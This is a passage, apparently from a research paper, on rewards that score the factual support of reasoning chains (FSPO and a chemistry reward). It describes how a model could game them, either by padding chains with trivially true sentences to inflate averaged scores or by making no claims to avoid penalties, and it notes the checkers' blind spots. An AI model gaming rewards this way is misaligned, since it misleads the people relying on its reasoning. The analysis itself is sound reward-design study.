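A model can also pad its chain with statements that are true but useless. FSPO averages the sentence scores, so three supported sentences and one contradicted sentence score 0.5. If the model adds six trivial sentences that the passages support, such as restatements of the bridge's name, the average rises to 0.8 even though the false claim is still there. FSPO's chains were no longer than those from ordinary training, which is some evidence against padding, but trivial sentences could have replaced useful ones. The chemistry reward limits padding by counting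 each functional group only once and at most five groups.

If a reward penalized false claims without rewarding true ones, a model could avoid every penalty by making no claims. Its chain might then lack the related facts that help a model recall an answer. Both FSPO and the chemistry reward give credit for supported claims, so an empty chain does not earn the highest score.

Claims for which no reference exists are the hardest to check. If no document records Voss's birth year, an evidence checker should mark every guess as neutral. Comparing several attempts does not solve this, because the model may make the same wrong guess each time. As in ordinary GRPO, training does not reinforce an error that makes every answer wrong. But if a shared false claim does not affect the answer, each successful chain will count as support for the same mistake in the others.

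Even in chemistry, the checker covers only explicit claims about structure. It can confirm that a molecule contains a particular group, but not that the chain correctly explains how the molecule will react.
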